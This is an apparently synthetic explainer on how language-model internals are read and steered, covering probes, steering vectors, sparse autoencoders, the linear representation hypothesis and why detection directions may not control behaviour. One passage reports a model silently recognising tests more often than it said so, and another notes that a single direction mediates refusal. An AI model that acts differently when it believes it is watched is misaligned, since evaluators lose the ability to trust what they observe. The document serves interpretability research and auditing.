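# Which internal components of neural networks can be read and steered from outside

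## Reading and changing a network's internal state

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a designer. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, the model computes many intermediate numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can copy these numbers, and can also overwrite them mid-run to see how the text changes. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what networks compute, depends on both operations, as do several proposals for catching deception or other unsafe behaviour in AI systems.

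Changing a pattern that can be read in a network's internal state does not always change the network's behavior. For example, a researcher may find a pattern in the intermediate numbers that tracks whether a statement is true, but altering it may not affect the model's answers. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) raised one version of this possibility in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and called it a "predict/control discrepancy". Much of the theory of internal access concerns which parts of a network's state an outsider can read, which of those give control, and why the two sets differ.

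### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or fragments of words). As an example, we will follow the last token, "the", in the input "The cat sat on the".

The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "the" is the word's starting vector in every sentence that contains it. Such vectors usually have 768 to 12,288 numbers, according to *Week 2*, a Northeastern University course page on steering. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the Gaperon model, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

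This starting vector is the first state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Activation is the more general term for the vector a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input.

Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention heads. A head scores how well the vector at the current position matches the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of those vectors, passes it through a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information, and points out that a head uses separate computations to determine where to copy from and what to copy. In the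 example, information about cats or sitting can reach the position of "the" only through attention heads.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. Each neuron has an input pattern that makes it fire and an output vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires.

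After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides the results by their sum to give probabilities. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The next token depends only on the logits at the last position, which is the only position with access to the whole input because attention runs only backwards.

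Because every component adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full:

final vector = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

Multiplying each term by the unembedding matrix shows how much each head or MLP contributed directly to a given token's logit. Transformers rescale the vector before each block by an amount that depends on the vector itself, so the split into separate contributions is exact only if one treats that scale as a constant.

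Because of the additive design, an outside observer who copies the residual streams at every token position in the current layer captures all the information that later layers use. This follows from a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

There is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions,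 and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Who can look inside

An outsider can act on a language model through its prompt, its activations or its weights. Every user can write a prompt. Someone who can attach a hook, a small piece of code that copies or overwrites a vector while the model runs, can read or change activations. Anyone who has the model file can use the weights to retrain the model and to calculate gradients, the derivatives that describe how an output responds to a small change in any internal number.

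*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies auditors by their access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and analyse outputs. White-box access lets them see the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access falls in between and might, for example, let them see output probabilities. "De facto white-box" access lets them run any computation on the model through an interface, but not copy the weights.

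Authors define grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning only at the white-box levels. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of "grey-box testing" unless it comes with a list of what the testers could do.

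Outsiders can mostly only prompt the most capable commercial models. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often have only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for more access, though the company evaluates models and so has an interest in getting it. The paper's best evidence is a result from Anthropic, which looked for signs that its Mythos Preview model was distinguishing tests from real use. Such signs appeared in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while Anthropic used tools that read activations to estimate the rate of unspoken signs at 6.5%. The second figure is only as reliable as those tools, but black-box testing could not have produced it.

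Anyone can have white-box access to models with published weights, and much of the academic evidence comes from them. For example, the experiments in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) used four such models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Whether findings at that size carry over to frontier models has to be tested separately.

### Tools for reading

Most reading tools use the dot product, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates. If a direction in activation space represents a concept (the linear representation hypothesis), then the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how much of the concept is present.

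A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For an activation h it computes

score = w·h + b

and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. With w = (1, −2), b = 0 and h = (3, 1), the score is 1 and the answer is yes. To build a sentiment probe, one runs the model on positive and negative sentences, saves the activations at some layer, fits w and b to the labels, and measures accuracy on sentences that played no part in the fitting. The vector w is then a detection direction, the direction along which one can tell the property apart.

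A flexible enough probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of finding an answer the network had already computed. Ferrando and colleagues describe a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and measure its accuracy. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that activations correlate with labels, not that the network uses the information.

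Difference in means is cruder and needs no training:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then their difference, v, is (2, 0). The contrasting examples might be instructions that a model should refuse and instructions that it should follow. The two sets need to be similar in other ways, because if the instructions to refuse are also longer, v will partly measure length.

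Both methods require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), and h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of f, which drives most of its entries to zero. In the Northeastern example, a 768-number activation becomes a list of 16,384 entries, nearly all of them zero. People try to name each entry by looking at the text that activates it. The reconstruction is never perfect. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which the remaining error made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and another study in which such errors changed the model's predictions far more than random noise did.

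### Tools for changing

Steering means changing activations during a run, usually by adding a fixed vector, to change behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. Ferrando and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. When adding or subtracting a vector produces the intended behaviour, its direction is called a control direction.

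The formula doesn't specify where or when the edit happens. Huang (2026) explains in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that this matters because a model normally stores its computations for earlier tokens and reuses them during generation. Editing the last position of the prompt, editing each new token and editing every position in the prompt are therefore three different interventions, even with the same vector at the same layer.

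Ablation removes something. The simplest form sets a component's output to zero, and a gentler one replaces it with its average over many inputs. Researchers can also remove a single direction u, of length one, and keep the rest:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model answers "Italy" to one prompt and "France" to another. Copying the output of one MLP block from the France run into the Italy run changes the answer to "France", which is good evidence that this output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. To patch only one direction u, one subtracts (h·u)u as before, then adds the other run's component along u.

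All of these methods can produce errors that look like findings. Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that it never enters on real text, so its behavior afterward may be a poor guide to its normal operation. Later components also sometimes compensate when an experimenter knocks out an earlier one, which is called self-repair, so a small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

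### Cosine and the Jacobian

Two pieces of mathematics connect reading to changing. The cosine of two vectors measures how far they point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (3, 4) it is 3/5, or 0.6. Intuition from two dimensions fails in large spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016 in either direction, so a cosine of 0.2 between a detection direction and a control direction is well above chance even though the two are far from aligned. (Real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, so chance levels in practice can be higher.)

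The Jacobian is the matrix that says how each output changes for a very small change in each activation coordinate. Suppose a toy network has two activation coordinates and two outputs:

y₁ = h₁², and y₂ = h₁ + 0.1 h₂

At h = (2, 1), the outputs are 4 and 2.1, and the Jacobian has the rows (4, 0) and (1, 0.1). Multiplying the Jacobian by a small step gives the approximate change in the outputs. For a step of (0.1, 0), the predicted changes are 0.4 and 0.1, and the true changes are 0.41 and 0.1. Steering often takes larger steps, for which the Jacobian can be inaccurate because it is a local approximation. For a step of (3, 0), the predicted change in y₁ is 12, but the true change is 21.

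It also depends on the starting point. At h = (0, 1), the first row becomes (0, 0), so y₁ no longer responds to small steps in any direction.

Suppose h₂ stores some property of the input. A probe with w = (0, 1) reads it perfectly, but a step of 0.1 along that direction changes the outputs by only 0 and 0.01. A step along (3, 4), scaled to length one, has a larger effect, changing y₁ by 2.4 per unit to first order, compared with 4 for a step along (1, 0). The ratio of 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between (3, 4) and (1, 0).

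In a language model, the Jacobian of the logits with respect to an activation has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate. Computing it requires gradients, which is one practical reason access to activations alone is not always enough.

### Three questions and four grades of support

The toy network shows the difference between two properties that researchers often conflate. Information is readable if an observer can recover it from the activations, and behaviour is steerable if changing the activations alters it as intended. Shafran and Geva say the usual approach assumes that a structure that can be located can also be used, and that this assumption often fails. The structure may reflect a correlation in the data, and even when it has causal influence, interventions along it can be weak, inconsistent or off target.

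Reading and steering also require different evidence. Accuracy on new examples is enough to show that a component can be read, within the limits above. Showing that it can be steered requires an intervention and suitable controls. Huang includes random directions of the same size among these controls, to rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have had the same effect.

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They treat identifying a representation and controlling it as successive steps, and see it as an advantage that the second step can verify the first. This is fair when steering works, but a failure to steer does not mean the information was absent, as h₂ shows.

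A third question, which gets less attention, is whether any prompt could have put the unaltered network into the changed state. If so, the state is prompt-reachable. Steering can also succeed in a state that no text would produce, but this shows how the later layers respond to a vector they would not otherwise receive, and they may behave differently in ordinary use.

Claims about internal access also differ in how well supported they are, and there are examples of all four grades of support in work on the residual stream. One grade is the theorem, which is proved from stated definitions. For example, it is a theorem that the residual stream of Elhage and colleagues' simplified transformer, which leaves out the rescaling step, can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, whatever its weights are.

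Shafran and Geva's analysis of steering relies on two approximations. It takes the change in the logits to be roughly the Jacobian times the added vector, and it treats the softmax as linear, so that the change in the probabilities is roughly proportional to the change in the logits. The rest of the derivation is exact, but both approximations are reliable only for small steps.

A measured regularity is a pattern found in experiments that might not hold in the next model. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the token embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, though nothing in the architecture requires them to.

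A working picture is an analogy that suggests experiments and could be wrong in its details even if no one made a logical error. One example is the description of the residual stream as a communication channel with limited bandwidth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides another by comparing some of a model's activations to a theory of conscious access in the human brain, though it explicitly does not extend the comparison to the brain's full architecture.

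From here on, each conceptual model of internal access has one of these grades. Some have two, because a proof about an idealised network often comes with measurements on real networks, and the measurements are not as certain as the proof.

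## Concepts as directions in activation space

Probes and steering vectors both treat a concept as a single direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks really do store concepts this way. As Wattenberg and Viégas put it, a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the day of the week it mentions. Each feature has its own fixed vector v, and the number a that multiplies it gives the feature's strength in the current input.

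Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, split the claim into two tenets in the company's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal notes. The first, composition as addition, means that a network represents several features together by adding their vectors. To represent feedback in an informal style, it adds a "feedback" vector and an "informal writing style" vector. The second, intensity as scaling, means that a longer vector represents a more intense feature, or perhaps the model's greater confidence that the feature is present. If a text is only probably about Monday, the network adds a shorter "Monday" vector. Olah allowed that some features might only be on or off, and that these might not scale in the same way.

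Suppose the "Monday" vector is (2, 0) and the "informal" vector is (0, 1). An informal text that is clearly about Monday gives (2, 1), and a formal text that is only probably about Monday might give (1, 0). A dot product with (1, 0) measures "Monday" and ignores the style. Adding (2, 0) to the activation for another informal text leaves the style unchanged and gives the vector the network would have produced if that text had also been about Monday. So if the hypothesis is true, one vector is enough to both read and steer a concept. Park, Choe and Veitch describe these as two uses one might hope to make of the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (2023).

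The example is easy because its two vectors are at right angles. A d-dimensional space can contain only d mutually perpendicular vectors, and a language model probably represents many more features than that. If so, the feature vectors must overlap slightly, and a dot product with one of them includes small contributions from the others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover each weight.

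A linear readout needs more dimensions than a nonlinear one. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. Classical results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear readout. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that k² log m are enough. For ten active features out of a million, with all constant factors set to one, that is about 115 dimensions for a nonlinear readout and between 500 and 1,400 for a linear one. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can store many features in a linearly readable form. But a network could satisfy the weighted-sum formula and still hold features that no linear probe reads well.

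### Some concepts or all of them

People who argue about the hypothesis often mean different claims by it. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features gives little evidence about the features nobody has found. Linear methods mostly detect linear features, so they may miss other kinds.

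The strong form matters more for safety because listing everything a model is representing, and being sure that no dangerous plan is missing from the list, requires nearly every feature to be a direction. Steering sentiment requires only sentiment to be one.

The word "linear" is ambiguous too. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch calls the linear representation hypothesis "folk wisdom" and says researchers have used the term in at least three distinct senses. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), Veitch's work with Park and Choe connects three senses: concepts form subspaces, linear probes can measure them, and interventions along a direction can change them. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in their criteria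 for treating representations as the same. For example, rotating the activation space or stretching it along one axis can leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but stretching also changes the angles between concept directions. Whether two concepts are at right angles therefore depends on how the angle is measured.

### From measuring a concept to changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024) gives the most careful account of why one direction might serve for both reading and steering. The conference paper extends the group's 2023 workshop paper.

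They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ in that concept and in nothing else. For gender, "king" and "queen" are such a pair. The analysis applies to the last step of the model, where the logit of each token is the dot product of the final vector λ with that token's own vector γ in the unembedding matrix. When one compares two tokens, the softmax denominator cancels:

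log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the differences for all such pairs, including "actor" and "actress", point in one direction w. The dot product of λ with w then measures how strongly the model favours the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Under this assumption, this proves that a linear probe for gender works.

Steering a concept also requires leaving other concepts unchanged. Adding a vector u to λ shifts the log odds of every pair by the dot product of u with that pair's difference. A good steering vector for gender therefore has a positive dot product with w and a zero dot product with the direction of any concept that should not change, such as whether the next word is English or French. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the theory, calls this property causal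 selectivity.

In two dimensions, let w = (1, 0) be the direction for gender and z = (1, 1) the direction for language. Adding w to an activation raises the log odds for both gender and language by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds for gender by 1 without changing the log odds for language. The vector that measures gender and the vector that changes only gender are 45 degrees apart.

The causal inner product brings them together. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that also fixes what counts as a right angle, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. A causal inner product is one under which any two concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Using it amounts to a change of coordinates with an invertible matrix A and a constant vector γ₀:

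γ becomes A(γ − γ₀), and λ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

The dot product of the new vectors is λ·γ − λ·γ₀. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so the softmax returns the same probabilities as before, whatever A is. We can therefore choose an A that makes Aw and Az perpendicular. In the new coordinates, Aw alone can be used both to measure gender and to change it without affecting language. In the old coordinates, the steering vector is AᵀAw. If A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), it maps w to (1, 0) and z to (0, 1), and AᵀAw is (1, −1), as expected.

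This theorem assumes that all the pairs for a concept share one direction, and that there are enough independently variable concepts to span the whole space. For a real model, Park and colleagues also assume that such concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, which lets them estimate A from the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

Real models show the right angles the theory predicts, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same geometry turns up "practically everywhere", including places where it should not. This is a serious objection to the measurements, though not to the proof. Directions in such large spaces are nearly at right angles by default, so these angles are weak evidence unless arbitrary sets of words lack them.

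The theorem also covers only the final vector, where the logits are an exact linear function of the activation. People usually steer in the middle layers, where the equation for the log odds does not apply because many nonlinear steps separate the activations from the logits.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a further theorem on whether linearity could be an accident of a particular training run. Under certain conditions, this "all-or-none" result shows that a linear property holds either in every model that gives the same output probabilities or in none of them. The theorem doesn't establish which is true for any given property, so researchers still have to test for it.

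### Early successes

Researchers noticed linear structure long before they had a theory of it. In word embeddings from 2013, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Garg and colleagues also point to a 2016 experiment by Alain and Bengio on vision models, in which linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat or a dog more and more easily in deeper layers.

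Steering experiments on language models followed. *Activation Addition* (Turner et al., 2023) built steering vectors from pairs of prompts, without labelled data or gradient computations. The unaltered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but continued it with a declaration of affection after the researchers added a "love" vector. Other groups found directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Arditi et al. (2024) reported that a single direction mediates whether chat models refuse a request.

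The approach still produces useful results. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to steering. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself, so Astra generated short synthetic examples of repetitive and ordinary text and used them to find a direction that separates the two. The edit pushes activations along that fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. This supports the idea that a direction can control a behaviour, though the best push is different for every input.

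These are all regularities measured for particular concepts in particular models. Published examples also tend to be the ones that worked, so they cannot show how often a concept chosen in advance will have a usable direction.

### Where steering vectors fail

Finding that out requires trying many behaviours and counting the failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and concluded that steering vectors in their current form "are not a panacea". In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) then investigated why steering works so much better for some behaviours than for others.

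They tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, they took 250 questions, recorded the activations at layer 13 with the answer that matched the behaviour or attitude and with the answer that didn't, and averaged the differences. They then added the resulting vector while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured how much the logit of the matching answer rose relative to that of the other answer.

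On average the vectors worked, but for about a third of the questions overall, steering moved the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour being steered.

For some behaviours, the average difference was not much use even when estimated precisely, so too little data is not the explanation. With only 5 to 30 training examples, the vectors varied widely from sample to sample, but with 200 or more, repeated samples gave vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

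Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes neither question well. Steering also worked better where the activations for matching and non-matching answers formed separate clusters along the vector.

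These results come from one model, one way of computing vectors, and multiple-choice answers only, so the one-third figure may not hold elsewhere. The multiple-choice score also doesn't measure how steering affects the model's other abilities. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that steering vectors consistently made models worse at other things, often by a lot, and that many papers don't measure this or underestimate it.

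The implications of these failures for the hypothesis are less clear. Braun (2025) attributes them to a mismatch between a linear method and representations that are often nonlinear, in a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) also considers why the same vector works on one sample and fails on the next, and replaces the single global direction with a central axis and a plane around it, only part of which is sensitive to steering.

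A less radical explanation is that the behaviour involves more than one concept. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models while they either filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A researcher who averages over both kinds of example of "risk-taking" will get a vector that fits neither. This is compatible with the weak form of the hypothesis, since there may be two linear features where the researcher looked for one.

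In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) tried to test formally whether a steering vector encodes a concept. If it does, a sparse autoencoder should break the vector down into entries that include the one for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the right entry was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. But the test assumes that the autoencoder's dictionary has an entry for the concept and that the entry is labeled correctly. The result shows that two popular ways of finding a concept's direction disagree, and either could be at fault.

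### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026 John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University and co-author of the randomised-label check for probes, showed that a single direction can do too much, not just too little as in the earlier cases. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two experiments on common language models, each testing one of Olah's tenets.

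Changing only the length of a steering vector can switch a model to a different task, rather than change the intensity of the same behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, so that adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task and no other. One task is to write responses that a language model acting as judge rates as negative in sentiment, for prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. The other three strengths steer the model towards other tasks, rather than making the prose more or less gloomy.

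Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer a model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. If concepts composed by addition, the sum should produce both of the original behaviours at once.

Neither result is mysterious given how an MLP works. Let x be the distance along some direction. Three ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

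which is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is back at zero from x = 3 onwards. A few such groups, set to different distances, would give a different response at each of four strengths. For sums, take the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1.5). It is silent at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but at their sum, (1, 1), it outputs 0.5. These toy neurons show only that ordinary components can produce both effects, and the mechanism in the real models may be different.

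An obvious objection to Hewitt's vectors is that the network might never produce them by itself. They were found by gradient descent, which adjusted them to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities too much. With thousands of coordinates to adjust, this search could find a vector that works but is unlike anything the network normally computes. Vectors from a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder are at least derived from activations on real text.

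Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors made by averaging activations are more natural than those found by gradient descent, and sees no reason to accept it. Hewitt argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better and damage text quality less. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

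The point about performance is the weaker part of this reply. Which method steers better depends on the goal, and Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean of the differences is the optimal steering vector under their own objective. More importantly, steering well does not prove that a vector is natural. Olah's tenets describe how a network represents features when it reads text, and a trained vector may play no part in that. The missing definition could be that an activation is natural only if it is prompt-reachable, meaning that some prompt can produce it. That might rule out Hewitt's counterexamples to the hypothesis, but it could also rule out many ordinary steering vectors, since adding an average difference to an activation can produce a state that no prompt would.

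The request for a definition is fair, though, and there is independent evidence that vectors and behaviours do not match one to one. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt, without using an optimiser. The vectors steered about equally well, even though the cosines between them ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is close to a right angle.

The objection hardly matters in practice for steering, because anyone steering a model inserts a vector from outside and needs to know how it will affect the later layers, whether or not real text could produce it. It matters more for monitoring, because a probe reads activations from real text, and Hewitt's two experiments do not show that those activations violate either tenet.

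### How far the hypothesis holds

Other work does show a network breaking the tenets without an experimenter's help. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The networks learned to mark each position in the list with its own order of magnitude, so one token might be stored at a scale of 1, the next at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. Size therefore represents position, not intensity, and tokens at different positions are not stored in separate linear subspaces. This makes the strong form false as a claim about all neural networks. Transformers may well do this less often, since attention gives them another way to keep track of position. Some of their features also need more than one direction,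 such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, but a linear readout still works on those.

Measurements support the weak form well. Many concepts in many models have directions that a probe can read, and some of those directions can also steer the model. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and calls linearity in some contexts "an interesting approximation". But because of the counterexamples, researchers can't assume linearity for a new concept, or for a known one at an untested strength. A vector that passed its tests at α = 1 needs testing again before anyone uses it at α = 3 or adds it to a second vector.

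## Why the direction that detects a concept may not control it

The direction that detects a concept may differ from the direction that controls it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use Wattenberg and Viégas's phrase "predict/control discrepancy" for this mismatch between the features that predict a behaviour and those that steer it.

Anyone who steers with a probe's direction relies on four premises:

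1. The probe is accurate because the activations carry the concept itself, not just something that usually accompanies it.
2. The probe's direction is the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes.
3. Later layers use the information along that direction to produce the behaviour.
4. Adding a fixed vector, at the chosen layer, tokens and strength, changes that information in a way that produces the intended behaviour.

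A direction that detects a concept may fail to control it for four reasons. The probe may have learned correlated information, such as the length of a text, instead of the concept. Differences between activations that have nothing to do with the concept, called nuisance variation, may have tilted the probe's direction. The network may hold the information but not use it later. Or the direction may be fine and the intervention badly chosen. High accuracy on new examples is some evidence against the first problem and almost none against the others.

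Each of these explanations needs a different check. Testing the probe on matched examples that differ only in the concept shows whether it relies on correlated information. If nuisance variation is the cause, the difference-in-means direction should steer better than the probe's direction. If the network doesn't use the information, erasing it should leave the behaviour unchanged. A badly chosen intervention is the hardest to rule out, because another intervention that no one has tried might work.

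### How nuisance variation tilts a probe

A small example shows that the two directions can differ even when the concept is perfectly linear. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two bell-shaped clouds (normal distributions) in two dimensions. Their averages lie 1 apart along the first axis, so the difference in means is d = (1, 0). Both clouds have the same covariance, the matrix that describes how the coordinates vary together within a cloud:

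Σ = 0.1 I + uuᵀ, with u = (0.6, 0.8)

I is the identity matrix, and Σ has the rows (0.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74). The clouds are therefore long and thin, stretched along u by something unrelated to the concept, such as how formal the text is.

The most accurate linear probe for two such clouds provably points along Σ⁻¹d. Here Σ⁻¹d is (6.7, −4.4). Scaled to length one, it is w = (0.84, −0.54), which is 33 degrees away from d. The clouds' averages are slightly closer together along w than along d (0.84 apart instead of 1), but each cloud is much narrower along w (a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.68). So a probe along w classifies about 90% of activations correctly, compared with 77% for one along d.

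The direction d is better for steering. Adding (1, 0) to every activation without the concept moves the cloud of those activations exactly onto the cloud with the concept. Moving the first cloud along w until its average probe score matches that of the second takes a step of (0.70, −0.46), which leaves it 0.54 away from where it should be. The probe can't detect this error because the error is at a right angle to w.

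How much the error matters depends on the later layers. If the behaviour depends on the dot product of the activation with (0.54, 0.84), a step along w doesn't change it, but a step of the same length along d does. The vector (0.54, 0.84) is nearly parallel to u, the direction to which the best probe has learned to give little weight.

The tilt can be much larger in a real network. In this example, the clouds' variance is 11 times as large along their longest axis as along their shortest. If the ratio were 1,000, the angle between the best probe and the difference in means could reach 86 degrees. The two directions coincide only if the clouds are equally wide in all directions or d lies along one of their axes.

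### Equal detection, unequal steering

Results from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), a large benchmark of how well methods can both detect and steer concepts, partly fit this account. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

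The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

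| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means has more than twice the steering score. This would be expected if nuisance variation tilts probes. Tilt can't be the only reason a direction that detects a concept steers poorly, though, because the difference in means still has a poor steering score of 0.239.

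Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the desired text more likely when added. It matches the probe at detection and steers more than five times as well. So one direction can often do both jobs fairly well, but training a vector for detection alone is a bad way to find it. Selecting better detectors doesn't improve steering either. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to choose the autoencoder entry that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

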